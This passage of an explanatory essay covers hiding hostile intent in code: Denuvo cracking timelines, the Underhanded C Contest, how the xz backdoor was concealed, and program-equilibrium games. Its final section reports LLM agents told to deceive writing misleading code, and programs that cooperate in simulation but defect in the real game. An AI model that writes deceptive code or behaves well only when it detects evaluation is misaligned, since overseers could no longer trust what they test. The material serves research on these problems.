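Game publishers use protectors to stop people from copying their games, and Maffia and colleagues note that the same features made these tools attractive to malware authors. Unlike with malware, the people trying to defeat the protection are the ones breaking the law. But there is a public list of protected games, with release dates, that includes those nobody has cracked, and the malware record has no equivalent.

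William Volckmann used such data to study Denuvo, a protection system for PC games. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, the study covered 86 games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Its main result, quoted in The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds*, was that games cracked very early had total revenue on average about 20% lower than the estimate for the same game without a crack. The loss shrank the longer Denuvo held, and was close to zero if it held for at least 12 weeks.

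TechSpot describes Denuvo as a stopgap for sales around the launch. According to heise online's *Games*, Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove it after 12 weeks "with minimal losses". Whether protection has succeeded thus depends on how long its user needs it. Many malware campaigns need it for only hours or days, a game needs it for about three months, and the makers of Gauss apparently wanted to keep their payload secret indefinitely.

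The time it takes to crack a game is a poor measure of how long its code takes to understand. Crackers only have to make the game run without its licence check, so they can leave most of the program unread. Only one cracker has to succeed, because everyone else can copy the cracked version. A game may also stay uncracked because few people tried.

### Source code that looks innocent

Packers and protectors make code hard to read, but hostile code can also be easy to read and still mislead reviewers. Scott Craver of Binghamton University started the Underhanded C Contest in 2005 to collect examples. Contestants write short, clear C programs that secretly do something wrong, preferably in a way that would pass for an honest mistake.

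The 2008 contest asked for a program that blanks out part of an image but lets someone recover what was there. John Meacham won with a program for a format that stores each pixel as three numbers in plain text, for red, green and blue. It replaced every digit in the chosen area with a zero:

```
               white pixel    black pixel
original       255 255 255    0 0 0
blanked out    000 000 000    0 0 0
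```

An image viewer shows the blanked-out pixels as black, but the file still has three digits where the picture was bright and one where it was dark. Anyone who opens the file as text can still make out black writing on a white page. The code contains nothing obscure, but a reviewer has to notice that the number of digits carries information.

Readers of obfuscated code usually know that they haven't understood it, and can refuse the program, run it or ask for help. A reviewer who reads Meacham's code may wrongly believe they have understood it. Deobfuscation doesn't help because the code is already simple, and rules that flag packers or high entropy don't help either. The reviewer has to compare what the program does with what it should do, for example by looking at the bytes of a blanked-out file. Even if the reviewer finds the flaw, the author can call it a mistake, which would be hard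 to say of a private instruction set.

The contest proves that people can write such code, but it can't show how often reviewers would miss it, because the judges knew that every entry was hostile and contestants submitted programs small enough to read in full.

The backdoor in xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include, got past people who had no warning that the code was hostile. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project since 2021 and had earned the right to publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version whose backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands on some machines through their remote login service.

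Jia Tan combined both ways of hiding. He or she disguised the backdoor, which was compiled code, and stored it in files that supposedly tested how xz handles compressed data. Files of scrambled bytes would look odd in many projects, but a compression library needs them. Extra lines in a build script extracted the code and added it to the library. Those lines were in the release archive but not in the public repository, where most reviewers would look.

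Jia Tan made another change in plain view, adding a stray full stop to a tiny program that checks whether a Linux security feature is available. The full stop kept the program from compiling, so one of the project's two build systems treated the feature as missing and left it out.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the XZ Utils backdoor because logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He reported it on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the backdoored version was released, and within days other analysts had worked out its main function. The project's innocent appearance had delayed suspicion much longer than the disguised code delayed their analysis. The case also has the same bias as the malware record, since undiscovered backdoors can't be counted.

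### Programs that read each other before acting

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before choosing an action. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) give the players three points each if both cooperate and one each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so in the ordinary game both defect.

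Tennenholtz showed that reading code can change this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one of his programs, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies earn three points each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most one point, so neither player gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone.

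CliqueBot compares text without analyzing what it means, so it has the same weakness as a virus signature. If someone renames one variable in a copy of CliqueBot, the original will defect against it. A later program, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, although each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's.

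No program can predict every other program, but DupocBot doesn't need to, because it defects whenever its search fails. A scanner normally does the reverse and allows a file when it finds nothing wrong. DupocBot's rule suits a reader with a single high-stakes decision, since obfuscated code can't exploit it. But DupocBot also defects against harmless programs it can't analyse.

A program could also run its opponent's code instead of searching for a proof, much as an analyst runs malware in a sandbox. Duclaux and colleagues point out that two programs that naively simulate each other may never finish. If a program could tell a simulation from the real game, it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game, much as malware behaves harmlessly when it detects a sandbox.

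Language models can read simple programs of this kind fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time with the original code and 84.2% after the researchers replaced all the names. Replacing names is a much milder disguise than control-flow flattening or virtualization, and the strategies came from a public library whose contributors had no reason to hide anything.

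The researchers also had agents write programs for repeated games, and told some agents to deceive. Before each new round, an agent could read its opponent's previous program. Only the deceptive agents often wrote code meant mainly to mislead, but they didn't score much better than their opponents. All the agents used the same model, Kimi K2. A deceived agent could also adapt in the next round, so deception might have helped more in a single game.

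*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a single decision. Models played card-betting games against fixed programs, one deal at a time, with no memory of earlier deals. Knowing the opponent's strategy improved a model's result by 0.72 chips per game on average, with a plausible range of 0.19 to 1.30. For five games, the researchers could calculate the worst and best possible responses, which set the ends of a scale from 0% to 100%. GPT-5.4 played about as well as possible when it knew the strategy and scored 81% when it didn't. The much weaker Llama 3.3 70B scored 53% either way. But the models received a description of the program's moves, so the experiment measures the value of knowing what a program will do more than the ability to work it out from code.

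The benefit varies when models receive the code itself. Rahmani and colleagues had five models write programs to beat 20 opponents. All five won more often with a reconstruction of the opponent's code than with no information, and most often with the real source. In *CodeClash* (2025), three models competed at Core War, in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory, and could read their opponent's code from the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened it most often, in 99.3% of rounds, but its win rate fell by 1.8 percentage points compared with matches without access. GPT-5 opened it in 12.8% of rounds and gained 7.8 points. The models played each other, so they couldn't all improve.

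In these games, players read the code that their opponents actually run. Duclaux and colleagues call full access a strong assumption. They also simulated games in which programs learn only part of the truth about each other, and cooperation increased as the programs learned more. Even in those games, what a program learns depends on the opponent's actual code. A hostile author may be able to show one program and run another, as Jia Tan did by publishing a release that differed from the public repository.
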